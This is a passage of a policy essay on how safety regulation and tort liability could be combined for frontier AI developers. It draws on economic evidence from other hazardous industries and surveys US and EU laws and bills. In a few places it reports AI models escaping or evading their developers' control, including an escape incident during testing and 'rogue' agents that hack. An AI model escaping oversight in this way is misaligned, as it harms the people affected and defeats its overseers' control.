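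This mistake would be easy to make. One legislature could set the limit and another could add the shield years later, or federal law could override the state liability rules that a state regulator had relied on. The regulator might not have recorded that it chose a lenient limit because it expected lawsuits to push developers to reduce risk further. To prevent this, a law could protect developers only under approvals granted after the shield took effect, when the regulator knew that victims couldn't sue.

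### What developers gain by lobbying

A shield makes a lax limit more valuable to developers. Without a shield, the developer with $100 billion would buy the comprehensive measures whether the government approved a risk of 0.5% or 0.1%, again assuming strict liability and victims who always win. A laxer limit would therefore save it nothing. With a shield, the laxer limit would save it $150 million, so the developer would have reason to spend up to that much on lobbying for it.

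The developer with $5 billion has a reason to lobby with or without a shield, because a 0.5% limit would save it $130 million without one and $150 million with one. A shield therefore increases the incentive to lobby most for rich developers, which also have the most money to spend on lobbying.

Without a shield, the richer developer might support a strict limit. A 0.1% limit would cost it nothing and would raise its poorer rival's costs from $75 million to $205 million, including expected damages. With a shield, supporting the strict limit would mean giving up the $150 million saving, so the government could lose the richer developer's support.

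A shield could also lead developers to prefer weak regulation to none. With no regulation, the richer developer would pay $300 million in precautions and expected damages. If a law approved a 1% chance of disaster and barred claims, the developer would pay only $10 million for the basic measures. Expected harm would rise from $200 million to $2 billion. The people at risk are unlikely to lobby as hard as the developer, because each faces only a small part of the risk and nobody knows who the victims will be.

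When victims can sue, a developer that has persuaded a regulator to accept a lax limit still has to persuade a jury that it was careful. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci cite the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, who argue that splitting power among several regulators reduces the risk of capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees. Keeping courts involved splits power in a similar way, although the jury is a weaker check if it weighs the regulator's approval heavily.

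Schwartz argues that judges shouldn't rule on whether special interests have captured Congress or its agencies. Judges may be badly placed to decide that, but a legislature can consider the danger of capture before it creates a shield. To reduce this danger, Ball suggests requiring certifiers' staff to sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many of them can come from the industry. These rules would make certifiers more independent, but the developers they certify would still save money whenever a standard became laxer.

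## Evidence from other hazardous industries

Nobody can measure how liability affects the risk of an AI catastrophe, because such catastrophes would be too rare. If five developers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing one, a catastrophe would happen about once every 200 years. If liability halved the risk, one would happen about every 400 years, and no study could detect the difference. Economists have instead studied industries in which many companies cause harm often enough to count, such as chemicals, oil, fuel storage and medical devices.

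### Companies that can't pay

The clearest evidence that companies take less care when they can avoid paying comes from toxic waste. The American Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites, even ones that have shut down. A cleanup costs $43 million on average and can bankrupt a subsidiary, so it matters whether the government can make the parent company pay instead. Federal courts in some parts of the country used to hold a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or even if it could have. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had directly run the polluting facility.

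*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares plants in regions where this ruling gave parent companies new protection with plants in regions where courts had already taken the narrower view. Over the next five years, toxic ground pollution, such as waste put in landfills, rose by 5–9% at the first group of plants relative to the second. The first group also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Their output and employment hardly changed, so the extra pollution came from less care rather than more activity. It came mostly from the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's theory predicts.

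The increase is modest, but so was the legal change, since subsidiaries still had to pay whatever they could. A greater limitation is that the study measures routine pollution. A plant manager knows roughly how much waste the plant produces, but a developer may not know how much a missing safeguard adds to the risk of a disaster. The finding is most relevant to developers that belong to larger companies, because a parent's wealth makes a developer more careful only if victims can collect damages from the parent.

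Companies can also avoid liability by leaving dangerous work to small firms. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure, which gives a company time to disappear before anyone sues. They found that small corporations entered risky industries at a higher rate as companies became more exposed to lawsuits, and argued that larger companies were spinning off hazardous work. But they counted companies, not injuries, and tougher liability could attract small firms through ordinary competition even if nobody was trying to avoid paying.

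*Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares toxic releases across American states as their liability laws changed. It finds that strict liability made releases rarer and less severe, once the analysis accounts for the possibility that pollution influenced which states adopted strict liability. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes because they had fewer assets to lose, but the number of small firms didn't clearly grow.

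Small firms that can't afford to train a frontier model can still build on one. A developer worried about lawsuits could sell access to its model and leave the riskiest uses to start-ups with few assets.

Large companies sometimes fail to pay too. Akey and Appel note that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sought $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from the mining company Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of its claims.

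A company that can afford to pay damages may still bet that it won't have to. Shapira and Zingales, in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing*, used internal documents that came out in trials to study pollution that eventually cost DuPont about $1 billion. They rule out ignorance and bad management as explanations. DuPont could expect to profit from polluting at any reasonable estimate of its chance of getting caught, even if preventing the pollution would have cost less than the damage to people's health. Lawsuits, regulation and concern for its reputation all failed to deter it, partly because the company controlled the information that outsiders needed. A single case that came to light because things went badly wrong can't show how often deterrence fails. But DuPont resembles a rich AI developer more closely than small polluters do, because frontier developers also control most of the information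 about their own risks.

### Making companies show that they can pay

In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage that their own assets couldn't cover. Insurers set premiums according to each driller's ability to pay and its safety record. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to compare how small and large drillers responded. Small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably after the law took effect, while large drillers' violations didn't change, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

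The law also led many small drillers to produce less and those with the worst environmental records to leave the industry. Larger firms with better records took over most of the production. Some high-cost drilling stopped, and its harm to society may have exceeded its benefits. This is what Shavell's theory predicts when people who can't pay for accidents have to buy insurance. The main weakness of the comparison is that large and small drillers differ in other ways, so something else that happened around 2001 could have affected only the small ones.

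Later events in Texas show how companies can get around such a requirement. By April 2026, the state had more than 12,000 orphaned wells, which have no known owner or none that can pay to seal them. *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (Oil & Gas Watch, 2026) reports that the number had risen by 37% in a year. Large companies sell aging wells to smaller ones, which sell them to even smaller ones. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that the least valuable wells are especially likely to go to the least valuable firms. Sold wells produce about as much as comparable ones but are less likely to be sealed.

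Many drillers have to post a bond, which they get back when they seal their wells. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes bonds so small that companies have little reason to recover them. One company, Remnant, started buying old wells in 2015, acquired several hundred, and filed for bankruptcy within four years. Texas might have even more orphaned wells without its 2001 law, so these figures don't contradict Boomhower. But they suggest that the required amount has to keep up with the cost of the harm, and that the requirement has to apply to whoever buys the asset. A failing AI developer could sell its models to a company with almost nothing to lose, and a law that applied only to the original developer's finances would not cover the buyer.

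Studies of underground fuel tanks provide clearer numbers. Federal regulations from 1988 require tank owners either to buy at least $1 million of insurance per leak or to join a state program with similar coverage (Cato Institute, *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents*). *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) followed individual facilities for 14 years and found that when a state ended its program and owners switched to private insurance, leaks fell by more than 20%. In one state, this prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved over $400 million in cleanup costs. Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace tanks likely to leak.

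This result comes from comparing private insurance with a government program, so it doesn't show that insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones. It is better evidence about what could go wrong if a government covered AI disasters itself without charging riskier developers more.

Fuel tanks are also much easier to insure than frontier AI. The savings work out to roughly $130,000 per leak, so a $1 million policy would usually cover the whole cost, whereas no available policy would come close to covering an AI catastrophe. Insurers could also use records of thousands of past leaks to learn which tanks were dangerous.

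Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail*, explain why policies other than insurance worked badly for underground storage tanks. Small companies escaped fines by going bankrupt, and they ignored safety mandates because regulators couldn't afford to monitor everyone. A government could easily afford to monitor a handful of AI developers, so this argument for relying on insurers is much weaker for frontier AI.

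### Liability on top of regulation

The studies of *Bestfoods* and fuel tanks also help show whether liability adds anything when companies are already regulated. Federal waste rules applied to both groups of plants that Akey and Appel compared, and those rules didn't change when the Supreme Court protected parent companies. Federal technical standards for fuel tanks applied whether owners used a state program or private insurance. In both cases, companies under the same regulations did less harm when it cost them more.

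So liability and insurance encouraged precautions that regulation had not brought about. Some of these may already have been required by rules that regulators didn't enforce. The studies also don't establish that every extra precaution was worth its cost, and neither tested what liability would have achieved without regulation.

Bentata (2014), in *On the joint use of safety regulation and civil liability*, argues from French environmental cases that judges and regulators encourage care in different ways and give each other useful information. When companies have complied with environmental regulations, French judges have mostly looked for mismanagement and careless behavior, which are hard to regulate in advance. They have also been harsher on heavily regulated companies than on smaller private ones. This suggests that the division of labor described by De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci exists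 in practice. But court decisions show only what judges punish, not whether companies become more careful as a result.

Regulators can also make lawsuits possible by publishing what they know. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of injuries and malfunctions from medical device makers and normally makes them public. But from 1999 to 2019, it also collected 5.8 million reports in a database the public couldn't see. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) studied 45 leading device makers and found that lawsuits became more likely as public reports increased, but not as hidden reports did. The FDA didn't choose devices for the hidden database at random, so other differences between devices may explain part of this. But the finding is consistent with lawyers' accounts of searching the FDA's public database for cases. A government that kept AI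 incident reports confidential to encourage honesty would probably weaken liability too.

### When approval blocks lawsuits

In American law, FDA approval affects the liability of drug makers and medical device makers differently. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review of devices, protects manufacturers from many lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* explains that the ruling covers claims of strict liability and of negligent design, testing or labeling, to the extent that they would impose requirements different from the federal ones.

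A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court upheld an award to a musician who had lost an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, although the FDA had approved the drug's warning label. The law firm Spilman Thomas & Battle attributes the difference to the wording of the statutes. Congress included a clause overriding state requirements in the law on devices, but the rest of the food and drug law doesn't directly address whether it overrides them.

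Researchers can learn more about the effect of a compliance defense by studying how device makers reacted when their legal protection changed than by comparing injuries from drugs with injuries from devices. Drugs and devices fail in different ways, and their regulation has different histories. *Reassessing the Regulation of High Risk Medical Device Cases* (Rabin and Picard, 2019) describes how drugs already had to pass a safety review before sale when Congress extended such reviews to devices in 1976.

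*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) found that after *Riegel*, device approvals rose in high-risk categories relative to low-risk ones. Manufacturers therefore seem to respond to a liability shield, but patients weren't necessarily worse off, because a risky device can save the life of someone with no better option. Doctors' treatment decisions also changed, in a way consistent with liability shifting from manufacturers to doctors. A shield for AI developers might similarly shift liability to hospitals and other businesses that use their models.

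*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) comes closest to measuring how a shield affects safety. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices carry the most risk and generally need premarket approval. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show only that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, and makers of Class I devices generally just register their facilities. Rogers studied what happened when the FDA moved types of device to a lower class, comparing them with similar types it hadn't moved.

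| Change | Rules and liability before | Rules and liability after | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class III to Class II | Demanding review, legal protection | Lighter review, legal protection | No consistent change |
| Class II to Class I, 1998 | Lighter review, legal protection | No review, no protection | Hospitalizations fell by 61–71% |
| Class II to Class I, 2015 | Lighter review, no protection | No review, no protection | No detectable change |

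Hospitalizations fell only when manufacturers lost legal protection. Rogers attributes much of the decline to liability, because safety improved more at large manufacturers, which can't escape damages through bankruptcy as easily as small ones can. Among larger companies, the chance of at least one new patent that emphasized safety rose by more than 150%, while smaller companies responded less.

The 1998 change made devices much safer, but it removed the FDA's review and manufacturers' protection from liability at the same time, so it can't show by itself what happens when companies face both regulation and liability. In 2015, removing the review for devices whose manufacturers were already liable made no detectable difference to safety. If both results held for the same devices, removing the protection while keeping the review would also have made them safer. This is the best available evidence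 that liability can improve safety beyond what a regulator has approved, but it is an inference from different devices in different years.

There is also some doubt about how much protection manufacturers lost in 1998. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the lighter review didn't impose federal safety requirements of the kind that would block state lawsuits. Rogers writes that many Class II devices had substantial protection in the 1990s, but if *Lohr* had already removed much of it, something else may explain part of the improvement. The figures also count reported harm without adjusting for how often doctors used each device, though the results were similar for the 15 device types where Rogers could make that adjustment.

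A bigger problem for applying this to AI is that the FDA chose devices that were relatively safe and well understood. Rogers estimates that moving a device from Class II to Class I reduced the share of reports involving serious harm only if that type of device had existed for at least about 63 years. For moves from Class III to Class II, the threshold was about 30 years. Frontier AI is much younger, and many of its failures are still unknown.

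The lighter FDA review was also weak, so it isn't surprising that removing it did little harm. A government that approved a frontier model's risk level would presumably examine the model more closely. The device evidence therefore supports keeping developers liable for ordinary harms they can pay for, but not replacing a demanding review with liability. It is of little use for judging how liability would work for catastrophes, since the improvement depended on manufacturers having enough money to pay.

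None of these studies compares the same hazard under regulation alone, liability alone and both together. Testing Shavell's model properly would require that comparison, but it would be hard to make because legislatures rarely change one instrument and nothing else.

### Effects on useful products

Liability can encourage companies to invent safer products, but it can also discourage them from inventing anything. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers with different liability costs. At the average cost in the sample, liability increased research spending relative to company size by 15%. At very high costs, liability reduced it.

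These figures compare companies in the 1980s, so they may partly reflect that companies that do more research sell newer products, which cost more to insure. Galasso and Luo's earlier work supports the same conclusion. When some states reduced doctors' liability, patenting of medical devices fell there relative to other states, presumably because doctors had less reason to want safer equipment. For AI, the negative effect at very high costs may matter more, because a developer's potential liability for a disaster could exceed everything it owns.

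Actual lawsuits have a different effect from the threat of them. Galasso and Luo found that while a device maker was fighting a major group of lawsuits, its chance of applying for FDA permission to sell a new product in the category being litigated fell by about 40%, from 37% in a normal year to about 22%. Its competitors in that category also applied less often, but their decline was half as large. Applications in other categories and patenting did not decline, and new products returned to their earlier rate about two years after the lawsuits ended.

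Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits seemed safer. They led to fewer reports of death and injury, and such reports made up a smaller share of all reports. But it is hard to know how much safer the devices were without data on how often doctors used each one.

The lawsuits typically lasted about seven years, which would be a very long delay in an industry that replaces its models every few months. Lawyers warned companies that a redesign could help prove the old design was defective, which may have caused part of the delay. If AI developers received the same advice, they might hesitate to add a safeguard after an incident, when it would be most useful.

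Regulation can suppress innovation too. Premarket approval costs a medical device maker $75 million on average, compared with $24 million for a lighter review. Rogers found that when the FDA moved devices from premarket approval to the lighter review, patent filings and applications for new devices rose by 140–315%. Small and inexperienced companies responded most. Leading AI developers could easily afford a $75 million review, but a similar requirement could keep out smaller competitors.

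The best evidence that liability can suppress useful products comes from suppliers to makers of medical implants. After a maker of jaw implants filed for bankruptcy, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that innovation in medical implants then fell sharply compared with other devices, even though polymer patenting hardly changed. Large suppliers had withdrawn from the implant market because they could face enormous damages over a product that earned them very little.

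A frontier developer resembles DuPont in this case when it sells access to a general-purpose model to a start-up that makes a medical tool. If the start-up goes bankrupt after an accident and the patients sue the developer, the developer may stop serving medical companies. A government could reduce this risk by requiring the start-up to carry enough insurance that patients could collect from the insurer instead.

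## How current laws and bills combine regulation and liability

No government yet formally approves a frontier model's level of risk and then leaves its developer liable for any harm the model still causes. American states mostly require disclosure and leave ordinary tort law in place. The European Union requires developers to reduce risks and is about to make it easier for injured people to sue them. Several federal bills in the United States would go further, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

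### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

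SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A framework has to address risks that meet this definition, but each developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

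A developer that breaks its own framework can owe a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so it might save money by skipping a promised safeguard that costs $20 million. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version AI Frontiers described in 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Lawmakers then agreed to bring the bill closer to California's law and lowered the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. The legislature originally defined a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the amended law uses California's definition. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident.

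Neither law lets accident victims sue a developer for violating it. Only the state can seek penalties, although SB 53 lets employees sue if a developer punishes them for reporting a danger. Victims can still bring ordinary tort claims, and complying with either law is at most evidence that the developer was careful.

Violating SB 53 might matter more in court than complying with it. American courts often treat breaking a safety rule as proof of negligence. A victim could argue that a developer's safety framework counts as such a rule, because SB 53 makes it illegal for the developer to break it. A court might answer that SB 53 is a disclosure law rather than a safety rule. If courts accepted the victim's argument, developers would have a stronger reason to follow their frameworks, but also a reason to promise less in them.

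### The Trump administration's preference for lawsuits

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to Bloomberg (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). On September 15, Bessent told a House committee that the government should not give developers a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". A week later, he told CNBC that the government would not become a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

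Bessent's testimony came days after Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown in AI development. But Amodei asked only for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He was probably asking to let competitors discuss safety without breaking antitrust law, which wouldn't stop anyone harmed by a model from suing. Bessent's description better fits an Illinois bill to limit liability for AI harms, which Bracken says OpenAI had backed.

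Bessent is right that a government could weaken developers' incentives by absolving them of responsibility. But a government can regulate safety by approving models and still leave developers open to lawsuits, because the legislature decides what effect approval has in court. The case for keeping liability doesn't show that lawsuits can replace regulation, especially for disasters that would cost more than a developer could pay.

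The administration hasn't always favored broad liability either. Its March 2026 policy framework said that developers should not be responsible when third parties misuse their tools and that Congress should avoid open-ended liability, according to The Fulcrum. If Congress followed that advice, a developer might owe nothing after a terrorist used its model to make a weapon, but it could still be liable if its model escaped during a test. Bessent's own example of a developer's responsibility was such an escape, the Hugging Face hack, which Bessent blamed on OpenAI's management.

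Relying on existing law also leaves questions that courts haven't settled. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, who says it is unclear whether developers must secure their models so they don't contribute to harm, or whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

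Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, who spoke at a Senate hearing in September, thought state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could both hold AI developers accountable. He still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for them.

The administration has asked companies to take some precautions. In September, AI executives signed a commitment to safety controls and audits that Trump called "morally binding". In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but didn't specify the consequences of not doing so. By November, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force was urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies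 that report critical incidents. That would reduce the penalties agencies impose but wouldn't by itself prevent victims from suing.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". This covers large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no equivalent of California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Since August 2025, developers of new models that pose such risk have had to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

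The EU doesn't require developers to get approval before they release a model. They can follow a 2025 code of practice, under which each developer states what level of risk it considers acceptable, decides whether its model meets that level and reports its reasoning to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission can then demand stronger safeguards or order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. This goes beyond disclosure, but the developer still proposes the acceptable level, and the Commission doesn't formally accept that level just by not objecting.

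Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. Such a fine can deter carelessness before anyone is hurt, so the regulator provides part of the incentive that would otherwise come from liability.

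The AI Act doesn't create a right to compensation, but it leaves existing rights in place. In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make some compensation claims easier. Victims would still have had to prove fault. But courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused its system's harmful behavior. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so each country's own law still governs claims based on fault.

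The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defective products. Victims don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but they normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

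Courts deciding these claims must consider the relevant safety requirements when judging whether a product is defective. If the victim shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, the court must presume a defect unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Courts must also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose court-ordered evidence, which gives manufacturers less reason to hide test records.

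It isn't clear how much the first presumption would help people harmed by a frontier model. A developer that ignored the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks would have broken the law, but a court would have to decide whether that duty counts as a product safety requirement. The presumption would be easier to apply if the law required a specific safeguard than if it imposed a general duty to reduce risk.

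Compliance gives a manufacturer limited protection. It is a complete defense only when complying with a legal requirement made the product defective. For example, a developer might escape liability if the law had forced it to include the feature that caused the harm. Meeting every requirement wouldn't be enough if the law still allowed the developer to make the model safer. The same would be true of an approved risk level, because a developer allowed to run a 1 in 1,000 risk would still be free to reduce it.

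A different defense could matter more for frontier AI. Manufacturers can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, although EU countries can restrict this defense. Some of the worst dangers of AI may be hard to discover with current methods, so a developer could escape liability for them. But a developer can't use the defense just because it didn't look, since the test is what anyone could have known.

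The directive also covers only some kinds of harm. Individuals can claim for death, injury and medically recognized psychological harm. They can also claim for damaged property, except property used only for work, and for lost or corrupted data, except data used even partly for work. Businesses can't claim for their own losses. If an AI cyberattack did $10 billion of damage, $9 billion of it to businesses, the directive would make the developer pay for at most $1 billion. The businesses would have to sue under national law, and the abandoned AI Liability Directive might have helped them do that.

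### American bills that would add safety rules

The Great American AI Act would come closest to pairing an approved risk level with liability. Representatives Lori Trahan (D) and Jay Obernolte (R) released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), large frontier developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to audits. Each would also have to hire at least one private verification organization to judge whether its safeguards achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would license these organizations, and its authorized budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year.

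Ball's proposal for private certification, described earlier, would give certified developers immunity from many lawsuits. Trahan and Obernolte's draft would instead leave developers liable by preserving product liability and other claims under the common law, the law that judges develop through their decisions. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Trahan said existing cases against Meta and OpenAI would go ahead.

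For three years after it passed, however, the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate what happens once a company deploys a model. A new state law making developers strictly liable would probably survive if it applied to released models, but might not if it covered accidents during development, such as a model escaping from a test. Victims of such an accident could still sue for negligence under the common law.

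Labor unions and consumer groups objected that the draft would override state laws, and the leaders of House Democrats' commission on AI said it couldn't be the basis for productive dialogue. The law firm ArentFox Schiff reported in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get out of committee.

Senators have discussed a different bill, which would require developers to design their most capable models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge that decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays Reuters' report that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating the bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and that it would override state AI laws. The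 senators hadn't published the bill's text. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

Whether this bill would block tort claims depends on wording that the negotiators haven't published. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Supreme Court treated common-law duties as state "requirements". If Congress overrode state "requirements" for frontier models without expressly protecting tort claims, developers could therefore argue that it had barred many lawsuits too.

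Anthropic's draft bill would give the government a narrower power to block models. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models. A developer could pay its evaluators as long as they remained independent. The bill sets a threshold of about 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found that a model crossed this threshold would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department could then stop the release only by persuading a federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend the model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

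The thresholds in Anthropic's draft resemble California's, but they would determine which models the government could try to stop, rather than what developers must plan for. A model that might do $900 million of damage would fall below the threshold, but nobody would have approved that risk. A jury in a negligence case should therefore give less weight to the government's failure to block a model than to a finding that its risk was acceptable. Press reports describe no provision on state tort claims, so it is unclear whether victims could still bring them.

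In November, Amodei outlined further legislation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These are all ex ante regulations, and they would supplement liability only if Congress preserved victims' legal claims.

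### American bills that would add liability

Trahan also released a separate liability bill, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, as a discussion draft on October 7, 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), and developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Such a rule would address Gabriel Weil's complaint, which Stanciuc reports, that under current law an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person without anyone being liable.

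The CLAIM Act and the Great American AI Act would complement each other, because a verifier's approval would do little to protect a developer in a case that didn't depend on how careful the developer had been. The published descriptions of the CLAIM Act leave open whether its claims would replace state tort claims or exist alongside them.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a narrower bill by October 1, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). It would make developers and users liable for hacking by AI agents, and both could face criminal penalties. Before introducing the bill, Hawley said it would cover reckless design by developers and reckless deployment by users. Recklessness is harder for victims to prove than negligence. A developer could be negligent without being reckless, so it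 is important that Congress not make this the only claim available to victims.

Other bills would apply more widely. The AI LEAD Act would let individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general sue in federal court over harm from AI systems. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary, the bill doesn't prescribe particular steps for developers and relies on liability to make them careful. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes another bill that would allow claims based on negligence, strict liability and warranties. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", victims wouldn't have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. This would help victims when a developer releases a dangerous model that nobody knows how to make safer.

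### Which regimes pair the two instruments

The table compares the main regimes. For the American bills, it describes drafts that could still change.

| Regime | Duties before harm | Does government approve a risk level? | Who can sue for harm? | Effect of compliance on a suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Publish safety plans; report incidents | No | Victims, under ordinary tort law | Evidence of care |
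| European Union | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report incidents | No, but it can demand changes | Individuals, for defective products; others under national law | Rarely a defense |
| Great American AI Act | Publish plans; undergo audits and verification | Indirectly, through licensed verifiers | Victims, under ordinary tort law | Probably evidence of care |
| Senate draft | Design models to prevent catastrophes | No known level, but it could block models | Unclear | Unclear |
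| Anthropic's draft | Undergo independent evaluation | No, but a judge could block models | Unclear | Unclear |
| CLAIM Act | None reported | No | Third parties harmed by AI agents | Little, since care is no defense |

Of the laws adopted so far, only the EU's combine a duty to reduce catastrophic risk with wider liability for harm, and that liability covers too few losses to give developers the full incentive that Shavell's model calls for. California and New York combine liability with disclosure. Their laws could help victims find evidence and help regulators learn about risks, but a developer can comply and still take far too much risk.

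The Great American AI Act would combine regulation and liability if it passed, but its protection for tort claims might be less complete than it looks. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her car had no airbag. Federal law stated that complying with a safety standard didn't exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Supreme Court still rejected her claim 5 to 4, because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices, and a duty to install airbags would have defeated that purpose.

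An AI developer could make a similar argument if regulators deliberately let companies choose among safeguards. But in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court allowed a claim over a type of seat belt that regulators had permitted, because preserving the manufacturer's choice wasn't an important aim of the regulation. So a regulator that wants developers to remain liable should state, when it approves a level of risk, that it is setting a minimum safety standard and that courts may expect more.
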